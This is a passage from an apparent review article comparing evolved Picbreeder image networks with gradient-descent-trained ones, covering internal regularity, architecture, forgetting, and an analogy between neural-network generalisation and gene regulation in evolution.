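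The order in which features evolved probably explains much of this. Suppose an early unit replaces horizontal position *x* with *x*². Later units that depend only on *x*² can't distinguish left from right, so any change to them affects both sides equally. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, before they looked like a skull. Gradient descent fitted all the pixels of the final picture from the start and could reduce the errors on each side separately.

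Since the evolved network fits inside the layered one, both solutions are on the same loss landscape, and the evolved one has exactly zero loss. The difference between them therefore cannot come from the final loss. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, because Picbreeder also had a different goal. People tend to like symmetry, and they kept breeding from pictures whose offspring were interesting. Unlike a fixed target, this favours networks that mutations change in orderly ways.

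Kumar and colleagues think the lack of a fixed goal may matter more than the use of evolution. They cite a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the original ones. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with an AI model choosing the pictures. In one of its networks, which drew a skull, the weights had fairly smooth effects but did not separately control features such as the eyes and mouth.

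Another objection is that the two networks had different architectures. Picbreeder's networks start small and gain units and connections as they evolve, whereas the trained network had its full size and dense connections from the start. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original sparse architecture instead, all three attempts got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success by keeping the evolved wiring within the layered version and retraining the other weights. Many units became symmetrical, but training never recovered the original solution. They also started with a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343. Its patterns became more regular. Removing the same number of weights by other methods did not have this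 effect, so wiring explains part of the difference.

The trained network looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined individual units, when they checked some combinations of units, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. Critics could still say that the same information might look regular in other combinations. Scale is a more serious limitation. The study examined three pictures in detail, each from a network that drew nothing else, and Kumar and colleagues say that many varied examples might lead a network to unify what it has learned.

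Gradient descent can also produce more regular internal structure if the loss rewards it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first, and penalise the first when its activity is hard to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. The method also sped up grokking. A transformer learning division modulo 97 needed about a twelfth as many steps to succeed on new examples as one trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. Open-ended search may therefore be unnecessary for producing regular structure, although someone has to choose what kind of regularity to reward.

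A network's internal organisation could matter even when its output is already perfect, because it affects what the network can learn next. Lehman and Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) with networks that computed the absolute value of *x*. They trained each network on positive inputs only, alternating many times between a different slope and the original. Networks built by hand with one weight shared by positive and negative inputs kept their accuracy on negative inputs much better than networks trained from scratch. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on pictures.

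The advantage depends on the change fitting the network's organisation, since a new slope on only one side would break the shared rule. The test also seems to measure unwanted interference more than duplication. A network with a separate weight for each side would represent the rule twice, but it would forget nothing, because training on positive inputs would leave the weight for negative inputs unchanged.

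### Would more regulation help organisms generalise?

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) applies the lessons of large networks to evolution. It treats the connections that control genes as parameters, past environments as training data and new environments as a test. In machine learning, the error on new data often rises as a network nears the minimum size needed to fit its training data, then falls again as it grows further. Large networks have many ways to fit the data, and training tends to find simple ones that also work on new data.

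Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation will likewise tend to evolve general solutions instead of responses to particular past conditions. He expects yeast to generalise better than bacteria, multicellular organisms to generalise better than single-celled ones, and older regulatory circuits to work across a wider range of conditions than recent ones. The article presents no new data to test these predictions.

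They would be hard to test by comparing living species. Yeast and bacteria differ in much more than the number of their regulatory connections, and multicellular organisms usually have smaller populations, in which drift is stronger. A better test would be to evolve regulatory networks of different sizes under the same conditions and then expose them to new conditions.

The experiments with boxes suggest a limit to what extra dimensions can do. The image classifiers had far more parameters than they needed and still relied on the box. Similarly, if two signals have always agreed in an organism's past, more regulatory connections won't reveal which of them will remain reliable. Varied environments might reveal it. Frank cites a 2008 study by Merav Parter and colleagues in which circuits that evolved under changing conditions performed better under new ones.
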